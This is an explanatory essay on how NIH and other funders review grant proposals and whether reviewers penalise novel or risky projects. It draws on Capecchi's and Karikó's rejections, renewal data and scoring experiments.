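# Conservatism and Novelty Penalties in Competitive Research Funding

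## How are competitive research grants awarded, and what counts as novelty or risk?

In competitive research funding, a government agency or charity invites scientists to submit written proposals, experts in the field judge them (peer review), and the funder pays for the ones it prefers until the budget runs out. Much of academic science depends on these grants, so reviewers' habits affect which questions scientists can study.

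Scientists have long complained that reviewers prefer safe proposals. Much of the complaint concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, report a perception that the agency is averse to risk and becoming more so. Some critics they cite blame reviewers' emphasis on preliminary findings, which are early results suggesting that the project will work. The complaint conflates two possible reasons for marking a proposal down, that its ideas are unfamiliar (a novelty penalty) and that it may well fail (a risk penalty).

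### One application through NIH review

The standard NIH grant is the R01, which NIH's *Research Project (R01)* defines as support for "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project" by a named investigator. It usually lasts one to five years, budgeted annually, and the investigator can then compete for a renewal. R01s and their close equivalents make up most of the agency's research project grants, according to NIH (2026). The overall odds of winning a research project grant fell in the 2025 fiscal year because NIH made fewer awards and received more applications.

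NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how a panel of scientists reviews an R01 grant application. At least three panel members write critiques and give the application preliminary scores for overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discusses the applications whose average preliminary scores fall in roughly the top half, so a few reviewers determine whether the rest of the panel considers an application. After the discussion, every voting member scores the application, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages these scores.

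*Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, explains how NIH calculates the score. Panel members vote privately, in whole numbers. NIH averages the votes, rounds the average to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten. If a panel of twenty gave the biochemist ten 2s, eight 3s and two 4s, the average would be 2.6 and the reported score would be 26.

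A score of 26 means more from a harsh panel than from a generous one, so for many applications NIH also reports a percentile. According to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from NIH's neurology institute (NINDS), the percentile ranks an application against the others that the same standing panel, or "study section," reviewed at its last three meetings. The University of Arizona tells its applicants that the percentile is roughly the percentage of applications that did better. If the panel reviewed 300 applications and 36 did better than a given proposal, that proposal's percentile is about 12. Applications that received no score because the panel didn't discuss them are included at the bottom of the ranking, according to an older NIH explanation, *Comparison of Success Rates to Percentile Paylines*. If 150 of the 300 were undiscussed and NIH left them out, the same proposal would be at about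 the 24th percentile.

The panel only advises. Programme staff at the institute that would pay read the scores and critiques with the institute's priorities in mind and propose a funding plan. An advisory council of scientists and members of the public also gives advice, and the institute's leaders decide.

About half of NIH's institutes, centres and offices simplified that decision with a payline, a cut-off in the ranked scores, until NIH dropped paylines in its November 2025 strategy. In an example from NIAID, a payline at the 12th percentile meant that the institute would automatically fund every R01 application ranked 12 or lower that had no administrative problems. The biochemist's application would just have qualified. According to NIH (2025), institutes sometimes passed over an application inside the payline and sometimes funded one outside it. The share of applicants who won could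 also differ from the payline. *Success Rate, Percentile Ranks and Grant Budgets*, from the general medical sciences institute (NIGMS), reports that the institute's success rate typically runs higher than the percentiles of the grants it funds. One reason is that a proposal which a scientist revises and resubmits within the same year counts once in the success rate and twice in the percentiles.

With more than 35,000 applications awaiting its January 2027 councils, NIH has told most panels to discuss only 30–35% of their applications (*Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, 2026). Those in the middle third are not discussed but can still be funded. NIH has also proposed to stop reporting final scores. Panels would still score applications as before, but applicants and programme staff would learn only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed".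 NIH asked for comments on the proposal by 13 October 2026.

### What the reviewers have to judge

For most project grant applications due since 25 January 2025, NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* sorts five older criteria into three factors:

- **Importance of the Research** covers significance and innovation. Reviewers score it from 1 to 9.
- **Rigor and Feasibility** covers the approach: the design, the methods and whether the team can finish on time. Reviewers score this from 1 to 9 as well.
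- **Expertise and Resources** covers the investigators and their institution. Reviewers give no number here. They either find the resources sufficient or explain what is missing, a change that NIH made to limit the pull of a famous name.

NIH's *Simplifying Review of Research Project Grant Applications* reduces the evaluation of a proposal to whether the project should be done and whether it can be done.

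NIH reviewers no longer score innovation separately, as they did before 2025. NIH now asks them how much new concepts or methods add to the importance of the work, and reminds them that a project with nothing novel may still be critical for a field. It also asks whether the approach is feasible, or "sound and achievable". The written criteria leave room for bold work even when feasibility is in doubt, because reviewers should then consider whether the chance of a major advance makes up for the uncertainty.

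No formula connects these judgements to the overall impact score. NIH defines overall impact as the likelihood that a project will have a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field, which combines how much the project could achieve and how likely it is to succeed in one number. NIAID tells applicants that reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit. Two reviewers could agree that a proposal is important, original and quite likely to fail, yet score it 2 and 6 without breaking any rule. Preliminary data can also count twice, since NIH mentions them under significance and reviewers may well rely on them again when they judge feasibility. If panels do penalise risk, one likely way is through how reviewers weigh the criteria.

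An R01 is a project grant. It pays for research that the applicant has described in advance, so reviewers can ask whether the plan will work. People-based funding supports a researcher on the strength of past work and promise, and leaves them free to change direction. The best-known example in biomedicine is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity. Stephan and Franzoni note that its grants last longer than NIH's and that it does not demand early results. Funding people is still risky, but reviewers assess a researcher's career instead of a list of proposed experiments.

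### Novelty, risk and feasibility

Novelty is how far a proposal departs from existing ideas, or how unusually it combines them. Risk is uncertainty about whether the project will succeed. Feasibility is narrower than risk and concerns whether the applicants can do the proposed work with the time and equipment they have.

Novelty, risk and feasibility are separate properties of a project. A team that borrows an image-processing technique from astronomy to examine tissue slides is doing something novel, but the risk is small if its pilot images already look good. Protein crystallography is decades old, but a project that uses it can be risky because nobody can be sure that a given protein will form a usable crystal. Stephan and Franzoni recall a saying from the days when NIGMS evaluated protein structure proposals, "No crystal, no grant." Reviewers wanted the riskiest step finished before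 they would fund the rest. A feasible drug trial can also be risky, because it may recruit every patient on schedule and still find that the drug does nothing.

Projects also fail for different reasons, and it helps to name them:

- **Technical risk** is the chance that the idea is wrong or the method does not work, whoever tries it.
- **Execution risk** is the chance that this particular team does not manage it, for want of skill, staff or time.
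- **Competitive risk** is the chance that another group publishes first.
- **Career risk** is what the scientist stands to lose if the project yields nothing publishable, such as a job or the next grant.

NIH reviewers look for technical risk under Rigor and Feasibility, and for execution risk under both that criterion and Expertise and Resources. No NIH criterion covers competition from rival laboratories or how a failed project would affect a young researcher's career. Career risk still matters because it can stop a scientist from submitting a bold proposal.

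Risk alone is not a reason to fund a project. Stephan and Franzoni treat risk as a combination of value and probability, and multiply the two. Suppose project A would be worth 3 points to science if it worked and has a 90% chance of working, for an expected value of 2.7. Project B would be worth 10 points and has a 30% chance, for an expected value of 3.0. B is the better bet, despite its 70% chance of failure. If B also has a 50% chance of producing a useful laboratory method worth 2 points, whether or not its main aim succeeds, that adds 1.0 and brings its expected value to 4.0.

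A reviewer who has to give one overall score may focus on B's 70% chance of failure without considering what success would be worth or what by-products might result. Stephan and Franzoni therefore propose that reviewers estimate values and probabilities separately and that a formula combine them. As of 2023, no funder had tried this in peer review, and it is unclear whether reviewers can distinguish a 30% chance of success from a 15% one in frontier research. The arithmetic still helps in interpreting the evidence. If B had a 15% chance of success and no by-product, its expected value would be 1.5, and a panel would be right to prefer A. A low score for a risky proposal therefore shows that risk was penalized, but not that the penalty was a mistake.

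### How studies measure novelty

Researchers cannot measure novelty directly, so they count features they expect to accompany it, mostly in the text and references of published papers.

One family of measures uses a paper's reference list. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examine every possible pair of journals that a paper cites. A pair is new if no earlier paper has cited both journals together, and it counts for more when the two journals otherwise have little in common. A paper that cites both a soil chemistry journal and a sleep medicine journal would probably score well. The assumption is that new ideas often come from combining distant bodies of knowledge, which is plausible but leaves a lot out. A mathematician who proves a startling theorem with tools from her own subfield may cite only the usual journals and score zero, while a biologist who adds a stray citation to a physics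 journal may get credit for novelty that the paper lacks. Stephan and Franzoni add that researchers have also used this kind of novelty as a stand-in for risk. It can be a very poor one, because a paper may cite only familiar journals even when the outcome of the research was highly doubtful.

Another approach, used by Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), is to identify the newest idea that a biomedical paper builds on and look up the year it first appeared in the literature. A 2014 paper that uses a technique from 2011 builds on a newer idea than one whose newest idea dates from 1985. Funders can use this measure to check whether they support work near the current frontier. It is less reliable for identifying originality, because the hundredth paper on last year's fashionable technique rates as newer than a paper that revives a forgotten hypothesis or combines two old ideas for the first time.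 The measure may also miss an idea so new that it has no settled name.

The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017 and others soon applied to papers, relies on what happens after publication. Take one paper and sort the later papers around it into three groups. Let *a* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Then

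*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The index runs from −1 to 1. It is based on the idea that when a paper changes the direction of a field, later authors cite it and stop citing earlier work, but when a paper extends existing work, they cite both.

Suppose six later papers cite only the paper in question, two cite it together with its references, and four cite only the references. Then *D* = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.33, which counts as disruptive. If the six and the two were swapped, *D* would fall to −0.33, although the paper would still have eight citations. If instead one of the references were a famous methods paper, so that 88 later papers, rather than four, cited only the references, *D* would drop to 4/96, or about 0.04, even though the paper itself was unchanged.

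As that last case shows, the index depends heavily on whom authors cite. A paper with a short or sloppy reference list can look disruptive because there is little for later authors to cite alongside it. The index also takes years of citations to compute, so nobody can apply it to a proposal. It measures the influence a paper turned out to have, not how novel the plan looked to a panel or how likely it was to fail.

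Reviewers see proposals, and a few researchers have measured novelty there. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) used the keywords of research proposals to measure how much was new. This is much harder for outsiders to do at NIH because, as Stephan and Franzoni point out, they have access only to the funded proposals. If the papers from NIH grants look conventional, outsiders cannot tell from the papers alone whether reviewers rejected bold proposals or scientists never submitted them.

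## What do famous rejected discoveries show?

A few ideas that grant reviewers rejected became famous because the scientists pursued them anyway and later won Nobel Prizes. Two well-documented examples are Mario Capecchi's plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells and Katalin Karikó's attempts to turn messenger RNA into medicine.

### Mario Capecchi and gene targeting

Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, wanted to change a gene of his choice inside a living mammalian cell. Cells can exchange matching stretches of DNA, a process called homologous recombination, so a cell given an altered copy of a gene might swap the alteration into its own chromosome. In a 1996 lecture, published by the Kyoto Prize (2019), he compared a cell's DNA to a manual of 1,000 volumes with 1,000 pages each. Gene targeting meant finding one particular page and changing a letter or a few sentences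 on it.

He had some evidence that this could work. When he injected many copies of a DNA molecule into a cell's nucleus, the copies joined in a row, all facing the same way, and his laboratory traced this to homologous recombination. But those copies had recombined only with one another, and he could inject more than a hundred of them into a nucleus. Gene targeting required an incoming molecule to find the matching sequence among three billion pairs of DNA letters.

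In 1980 Capecchi included experiments to test the idea in an NIH grant application. He recalled that the reviewers thought the chance of the new DNA finding its match was "vanishingly small" and the experiments were not worth pursuing. They had grounds for this objection to the technical risk. In *Mario R. Capecchi* (2007), a telephone interview from the day he won the Nobel Prize, he said that recombination of this kind was known in bacteria but that nobody had yet got it to work in yeast. He expected it to be rare in mammalian cells too, so he built a test sensitive enough to pick out the few cells in which it had happened. With such a test, the experiment could succeed despite the tiny chance in any one cell, provided the laboratory screened enough cells.

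According to the University of Utah's *Mario Capecchi, Ph.D*, NIH reviewers expected more from Capecchi's other experiments than from gene targeting, but NIH funded his application and the money allowed him to pursue gene targeting as well. The same profile later mentions NIH's "refusal to fund the work", which describes the reviewers' verdict better than the funding outcome. In The Daily Utah Chronicle's *2007 Nobel Prize Recipient Mario Capecchi on 2021 Award in Same Field* (2021), Capecchi recalls that NIH thought the experiments impossible and "therefore, we didn't get any money." His earlier accounts describe a narrower refusal. In 1996 he said that the reviewers rejected "this part of the grant", and in 2007 that NIH refused it "with respect to that project".

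The DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41* calls Capecchi's use of the grant a professional gamble. By 1984 gene targeting worked in cultured cells, and he applied to NIH again. The reviewers' critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Five years later he had the first mice with targeted mutations. NIH's reviewers had misjudged the idea, but an NIH grant apparently still paid for it.

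### Katalin Karikó and messenger RNA

Karikó's difficulties lasted much longer. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the machinery that makes proteins. Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, wanted to make mRNA in the laboratory and give it to patients so that their own cells would produce a protein they needed. In 1989 the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan hired her at the University of Pennsylvania, in a post without tenure. Rockefeller University's *Katalin Karikó* describes how the two hoped to treat heart disease this way and got human cells in a dish to make large amounts of a working protein that helps break down blood clots.

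Katalin Kariko spent much of the 1990s writing grant applications (Ahmed, 2023, *Katalin Kariko, scientific maverick who paved way for mRNA vaccines*), and Rockefeller University's profile reports that one after another failed. The reviewers' reasons are less clear than in Capecchi's case. The profile's guess is that they doubted a basic scientist in a clinical department could succeed where large, experienced mRNA groups did not dare to try, which would be a worry about execution risk.

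There were also technical reasons for doubt. Karolinska Institutet's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2023* (2023) explains that scientists considered laboratory-made mRNA unstable and hard to deliver, and that it caused inflammation. Barnathan called the idea "completely heretical at the time" in an interview for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty quality’* (2023).

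Penn expected its scientists to bring in grants, and in 1995 it demoted Karikó. The Academy of Achievement attributes the demotion to her repeated grant rejections, while Rockefeller University says her time in the post had run out without a promotion. Both may be true, since a scientist without grants was unlikely to get promoted. Karikó stayed because colleagues found money for her. Barnathan paid her salary, and when he left, David Langer, a young doctor she had trained, persuaded the head of neurosurgery to hire her.

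In 1997 Katalin Karikó met the immunologist Drew Weissman, who wanted to make an HIV vaccine. The mRNA she supplied set off strong immune signals, which made it unsuitable as a treatment. In 2005 they reported that chemically modifying its building blocks largely removed the problem. Penn still refused to restore her old rank, and in 2013 she left for BioNTech, the German company that later developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer.

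When reviewers rejected Karikó's grant applications in the early 1990s, she was aiming to develop mRNA therapies, not a COVID-19 vaccine. Scientific American's *Scientists behind mRNA COVID Vaccines Win 2023 Nobel Prize* (2023) quotes her saying in 2021 that she had "always wanted to develop it for therapies", and the interest in vaccines came with Weissman. Her applications also predated the solution to the inflammation problem by more than a decade, so a reviewer who doubted in 1992 that mRNA was ready for patients would have been right. It was harder to judge whether a modest chance of solving those problems justified a grant, though hindsight makes that decision look much easier.

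NIH did support some of the work. Its *Persistence Pays Off* (2023) says the agency contributed to the research behind three papers from 2005 to 2010 that the Nobel Assembly cited, and names its heart and neurology institutes as sources of support for Karikó. The article does not date that support, so she could still have faced a decade of rejections. Weissman recalled little encouragement from funders or journals, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* (2023).

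### Why a list of vindicated rejections proves little

The cases of Capecchi and Karikó show that reviewers can turn down important work, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more to bold proposals than to ordinary ones. Nobody keeps a list of the rejected ideas that would have failed, and we rarely hear from the people who proposed them.

Suppose that 1,100 scientists apply for 100 grants, and that ten of the proposals would lead to breakthroughs if someone paid for them:

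| Panel's decision | Breakthroughs | Other projects | Share that are breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded (100) | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Rejected (1,000) | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |

Suppose a panel funded 100 of 1,100 applications, and five of the funded proposals and five of the rejected ones were potential breakthroughs. The proposals it chose were ten times as likely to be breakthroughs as the ones it rejected. If it had awarded the 100 grants at random, it could have expected about one breakthrough instead of five. But if all five rejected scientists find money elsewhere, a journalist who later interviews the ten successful scientists will learn that the panel rejected half of them, which makes its judgment look poor.

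The missing cases can also hide a bad panel. Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 rejected proposals would have been breakthroughs. The rate is then 5% in both groups, and the panel has done no better than chance. But most rejected scientists give up for lack of money, and perhaps one in ten has a supporter like Barnathan to pay their salary or another grant to draw on. The public hears of only five vindicated rejections, as before, because the other 45 breakthroughs never happen.

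Even a complete count of rejected discoveries would not show whether panels penalize novelty, because a panel might reject a future breakthrough either for being unfamiliar or for being badly explained. To detect a novelty penalty, researchers have to compare novel proposals with otherwise similar conventional ones, as experiments on reviewers' scoring try to do.

### Grants that narrowly missed the payline

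Researchers can fill in part of the table by following work that reviewers ranked low. This is difficult with grants because, as Wang (2026) points out in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, a study of rules for choosing among rejected work, every application has scores but only the funded ones have observable outcomes.

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, an economic stimulus law, created an exception by giving NIH extra money. Its National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) spent some of this on R01 applications that it would normally have turned down. In *Citation Impact of NHLBI R01 Grants*, Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015) compared 165 of these grants with 458 that had met the payline. The extra grants were shorter and had smaller budgets. According to Wang's summary, the two groups' citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable.

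This counts against the idea that a payline separates good science from bad, but it covers only a narrow band of proposals. NHLBI's published plan was to fund applications from the 15.1 to the 25th percentile, or up to the 35th for early-career scientists. For the main group, it also wanted projects that could make significant advances in two years. The institute chose these near misses with some care, so we can infer little from them about a proposal at the 60th percentile.

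The result also depends on measuring citations per dollar, which treats a $500,000 grant whose papers receive 100 citations as equal to a $1.5 million grant whose papers receive 300. If the first dollars in a grant usually produce more than the last, this measure favours smaller grants even when their ideas are somewhat weaker. The lack of a clear difference also does not show that the groups were equal, especially in breakthroughs. If one grant in a hundred leads to a breakthrough, 165 grants should produce one or two and 458 should produce four or five, which is too few to reveal even a twofold difference in the underlying rates.

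*Project selection in NIH* (2015) used the same stimulus money to study the agency more widely and reached a conclusion more favourable to reviewers. Regular projects were of higher quality on average than the additional ones funded by the stimulus, and their quality varied more. An earlier version of the paper measured quality by the number of publications per project and their impact. The published abstract presents the results as evidence against the criticism that NIH is too risk-averse. The reasoning seems to be that if panels screened out risky projects, the projects they passed over should vary more in quality.

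That inference is weaker than it looks, because publication and citation counts tend to vary more as their average rises. The regular projects might have varied more only because they produced more. The choice of measure may also explain much of the apparent conflict with Danthi and colleagues, because a grant with less time and money can yield fewer papers than a larger one but just as many per dollar.

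### Manuscripts that journals rejected

Rejected papers are easier to trace than rejected proposals because authors usually publish them somewhere else. But they are an imperfect stand-in for proposals because a manuscript already contains its results. An editor has to judge whether those results are sound and important, but not whether the experiment will work.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals and found that editors and reviewers generally chose well. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62 of 1,008 manuscripts, and 757 of the 946 they rejected were later published elsewhere. The accepted papers earned more citations on average. Among the rejected ones, those that had reached peer review did better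 than those that editors had turned away at once.

The accepted papers may have done better partly because elite journals attract more readers. But rejected papers also did worse in a larger set of journals. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, they gained on average 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them.

The three journals in the medical study had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without peer review. But rejected manuscripts made up 757 of the 819 that reached print. If the editors' decisions had been unrelated to later citations, only about one of the top 14 would have been an accepted paper on average, and about a third of the time there would have been none. The result suggests that the editors had little ability to recognise exceptional work, not that they shunned it. If accepted papers had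 been ten times as likely as rejected ones to reach the top 14, the same advantage as in the invented grant competition, about six of the 14 would have been accepted papers.

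## Do reviewers score novel or risky proposals lower?

Scientists who take risks seem to lose support, at least when they try to renew a grant. The evidence on novelty is mixed. In one experiment, reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, but NIH has more often renewed grants whose papers were novel.

### An experiment with medical proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, built an experiment into a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for ideas on an endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 single-author proposals averaging about six pages. The top 12 won $2,500 each, and their ideas became the basis for a second round with $1 million in research money.

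The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it. They rated each proposal's likely impact on the disease, its patients or research from 1 to 10, with 10 the best, the reverse of NIH's scale.

To measure novelty, a librarian assigned each proposal Medical Subject Headings, the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The researchers then looked up every pair of a proposal's keywords in PubMed, the library's database of biomedical papers, and ranked the proposals by the share of pairs that no earlier paper had combined. For example, a proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 of them were new, its share was half.

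Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues first described the experiment in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012). They reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. The drop is modest, but it would have moved a proposal from tenth place, which won a prize, to seventeenth, which did not.

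The published paper instead reports that the most novel proposal had an expected score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after the researchers adjusted for the topic, the author's publication record and features such as the number of references. But scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Evaluators apparently preferred moderately novel proposals.

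The 2.67-point estimate is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers could assign evaluators at random, but they could not change a proposal's novelty without changing anything else about it, so they relied on statistical adjustments. Without any adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, too small to distinguish from zero. The novel proposals may have been better in other ways that hid the penalty until the researchers adjusted for them, but the larger estimate still depends on whether they adjusted for the right things.

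The sample also included only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had the data they needed only for applicants from the school itself. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is about 50 proposals, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the result.

### Why might evaluators mark novel proposals down?

The experiment gives firmer evidence about the effect of evaluators' own expertise, because Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals to evaluators at random. Evaluators who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. They also compared the keywords of each evaluator's papers with those of each proposal. The evaluators furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about one point higher than the closest ones. This pattern of harsher scoring by specialists held across nearly all the evaluators.

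A proposal's ranking depends a good deal on who reads it. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the closest expert's score alone, the average proposal moved 32 places from its position in the full group's ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. Some of the 32-place difference is noise in one person's opinion.

The researchers found no evidence that self-interest explains the two results, but their tests were weak. If specialists were trying to hold back competitors, they should have been hardest on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work. The researchers found no sign of this, and the effect of expertise did not depend on an evaluator's seniority or gender either. The standard error on the first test was about one point on a ten-point scale, so it could have missed a sizeable effect.

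Evaluators disagreed no more about the most novel fifth of proposals than about the others. This counts against another possible explanation, that evaluators were guessing when they met an unfamiliar idea, because guesses would have spread the scores out. It also counts against the common belief that bold proposals divide reviewers.

Boudreau and colleagues prefer to explain the scores by the limits of what evaluators can understand. In their account, specialists spot more flaws in proposals from their own area because they know what can go wrong there. Nobody specializes in an unprecedented idea, so evaluators judge it by the standards of existing research and misread it. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers acknowledge that the most novel proposals may have been worse on average. That can't be checked because there is no record of how all 150 projects would have turned out.

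Doubts about feasibility do not seem to be the main reason novel proposals score lower. Boudreau and colleagues reported in 2012 that these doubts could explain only a minority of the penalty. Evaluators in their experiment also had to score impact, not the chance of success, so the results are evidence of a novelty penalty more than a risk penalty.

Specialists may not be as harsh at NIH as they were at the medical school. The economist Danielle Li found that NIH panels were more likely to fund proposals that cited panel members, which suggests that closeness to a reviewer can help. Unlike the medical school's evaluators, NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals together.

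### Which grants does NIH renew?

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) is the largest study of risk at NIH. It measured how risky the papers from funded R01 grants looked, then checked whether NIH renewed those grants. The researchers had no access to rejected proposals or to individual reviewers' scores, which NIH destroys to protect confidentiality.

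They had data on 103,164 rounds of funding between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which led to a renewal. They measured risk in four ways and adjusted for the investigator's career and past funding, the institution, the year and the review panel. The table shows how many percentage points lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest tenth than for the least risky tenth. The last column, calculated from their estimates, also adjusts for the number of papers and the quality of the journals.

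| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal gap | Gap after adjusting for publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide spread between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | A paper with a high disruption index | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | Keyword pairs that the investigator had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | Keyword pairs missing from other grants funded through the same panel and institute that year | 4.0 | 3.0 |

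Disruption is measured relative to all PubMed papers from the same year, so "riskiest tenth" means grants whose most disruptive paper ranked in the top tenth of those papers.

These gaps are large. On the first measure, NIH renewed roughly 51% of low-risk grants and 42% of high-risk ones. It is less clear that risk caused the gaps.

Under the extreme-outcomes measure, a grant with papers at the 95th and 90th percentiles for citations counts as safe, while one with papers at the 95th and 10th counts as risky. A panel could reasonably prefer the first because its work is more consistently good. The gap between risky and safe grants more than halves after the adjustment for publications, as we would expect if panels were partly rewarding quality. But Azoulay and Greenblatt warn that this adjustment can introduce errors. If a risky project fails and yields few papers, and the panel then refuses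 to renew it, the shortage of papers is part of how risk led to the refusal, so adjusting for papers would hide some of the penalty.

Most of the gap in renewal rates between the least and most disruptive grants comes from the least disruptive ones, whose rate was 8.9 points higher than that of grants in the middle. The rate for the most disruptive grants was only 2.2 points lower than the middle group's, and it was no lower after the adjustment for publications. Panels could not have known a paper's eventual disruption index, so if they penalised the most disruptive grants, they must have been reacting to something else about them.

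A more ordinary explanation for the pivoting penalty is that scientists who move to a new subject may apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one, which the data would record as a failure to renew. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that the penalty was similar when the original proposal had already announced a change of direction. But in the February 2025 version of the paper, the results for that group are identical to those for the full sample, including the number of grants. It is hard to rely much on this check until they correct the results.

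The authors argue that each measure is flawed in a different way, so it is reassuring that all four point in the same direction. I find that persuasive up to a point, but the measures also share some problems:

- **The outcome is renewal, not a reviewer's score.** Some investigators never applied. Azoulay and Greenblatt think that most did, because the 2015 renewal rate in their sample (35.9%) was close to the success rate that NIH reported for renewal applications (34.5%).
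- **Grants without any publications are missing.** These probably include the projects that failed completely, so the study may understate the penalty.
- **The first panel had already removed some proposals.** If it rejected the riskiest ones, the remaining grants are safer than the full set of applications. The authors therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound.
- **Panels know things that the data leave out.** A reviewer may have seen that an investigator's new results were weak. The authors describe their findings as correlations and do not claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates.

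### Who pays the larger penalty?

New investigators, meaning those on their first R01 or equivalent grant, generally faced larger penalties for taking risks. Every extra 10 percentile points between the most and least cited papers was associated with a renewal rate about 1.2 points lower for established investigators and about 1.6 points lower for new ones. The penalty for standing out was about 80% larger for new investigators. The differences between the two groups on the other two measures were smaller and less certain, and the difference for pivoting mostly disappeared after the adjustment for publications.

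Reputation may protect senior researchers. Among members of the US national academies of sciences and medicine, standing out was associated with a higher renewal rate. However, the data included few such members, and the other three measures showed no clear difference, so this finding may not be reliable.

More novel grants were renewed at *higher* rates. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. The reward for novelty was about as large as the penalty for risk, and controlling for novelty barely changed the risk penalty. The same NIH project could apparently be rewarded for its novelty and penalized for its risk.

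However, the penalty for pivoting was more than 50% larger among grants with above-average novelty than among other grants. The authors see this as a sign that the penalty is excessive.

In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt now define risk-taking as choosing in advance to work on a project whose possible results are more spread out or less well understood than those of the alternatives. They still find lower renewal rates on all four measures and a larger penalty for new investigators, but they now say only that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for more novel research. The new definition is clearer, but it concerns the project a scientist chose, while the four measures describe the resulting papers, which may be more or less surprising than the project's risk would suggest.

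### How reviewers weigh weaknesses

Experiments with reviewers help explain why risk might hurt an applicant so much. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) asked 605 reviewers to score invented scenarios describing different risks. Judgements about risk dominated the scores. Reviewers' ratings of a project's approach correlated with their overall scores in every scenario, while significance and innovation mattered more in the control scenario than in the others.

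Reviewers' own tolerance for risk did not predict their scores, although some reviewers were consistently more lenient than others. If that is also true of real panels, recruiting more risk-tolerant reviewers may not lead a funder to choose riskier proposals. But these reviewers did not read real proposals or award money, and people may act differently when a colleague's grant is at stake.

Discussion among reviewers can lower scores further. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane et al., 2022) reports a field experiment on how reviewers respond to seeing others' scores for a proposal. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, the experiment suggests that reviewers lower their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raise them after seeing higher ones. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 8 out of 10 and another gives it 4. If the first lowers their score by two points and the second raises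 theirs by one, the average falls from 6 to 5.5, even though neither has learned anything new about the science.

This would hurt any proposal that reviewers disagree about. It would penalise novel proposals in particular only if reviewers disagreed more about them, and at the medical school they did not.

Companies seem to be cautious too. *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (Krieger and Nanda, 2022) examines how a global pharmaceutical firm chose among research projects and finds that evaluators emphasised feasibility. Lane and other colleagues studied the same tendency in an experiment based on a NASA robotics challenge. So the preference for workable plans does not come only from academic rivalry or the politics of spending public money. It may also be reasonable, since a firm loses its own money when a project fails. And a reviewer who picks the more feasible of two equally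 novel ideas is showing a preference about risk, which is not evidence of a preference about novelty.

### Why do the results on novelty conflict?

Journals appear to favor novel work. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy et al., 2022) examined submissions to 49 journals and found that manuscripts with more unusual combinations of references were more likely to be accepted. This is consistent with the results for NIH renewals but not with those of the medical-school experiment.

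The most likely reason is that the reviewers saw the ideas at different stages. Journal reviewers already have the results, and a renewal panel can look at several years of papers, so both are judging a novel idea that has at least produced something. The evaluators at the medical school had only a short plan from an anonymous author, so they had to guess whether the idea would lead anywhere. Novelty may well count against an idea until there are results and in its favor afterward, which would also explain why applicants are so keen to include preliminary data.

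The studies also define novelty differently. If scientists first combined two keywords in 2012, a 2014 paper that uses the same pair counts as novel in the NIH study, because the pair is less than three years old. It would not count in the medical school study, because the pair had been used before. The NIH measure therefore includes work that joins a recent trend, which is a fairly safe way to be novel. The medical school's measure includes only combinations that nobody had published, and even there the evaluators objected mainly to the extreme cases. Panels could easily reward the first kind of novelty and penalise the second.

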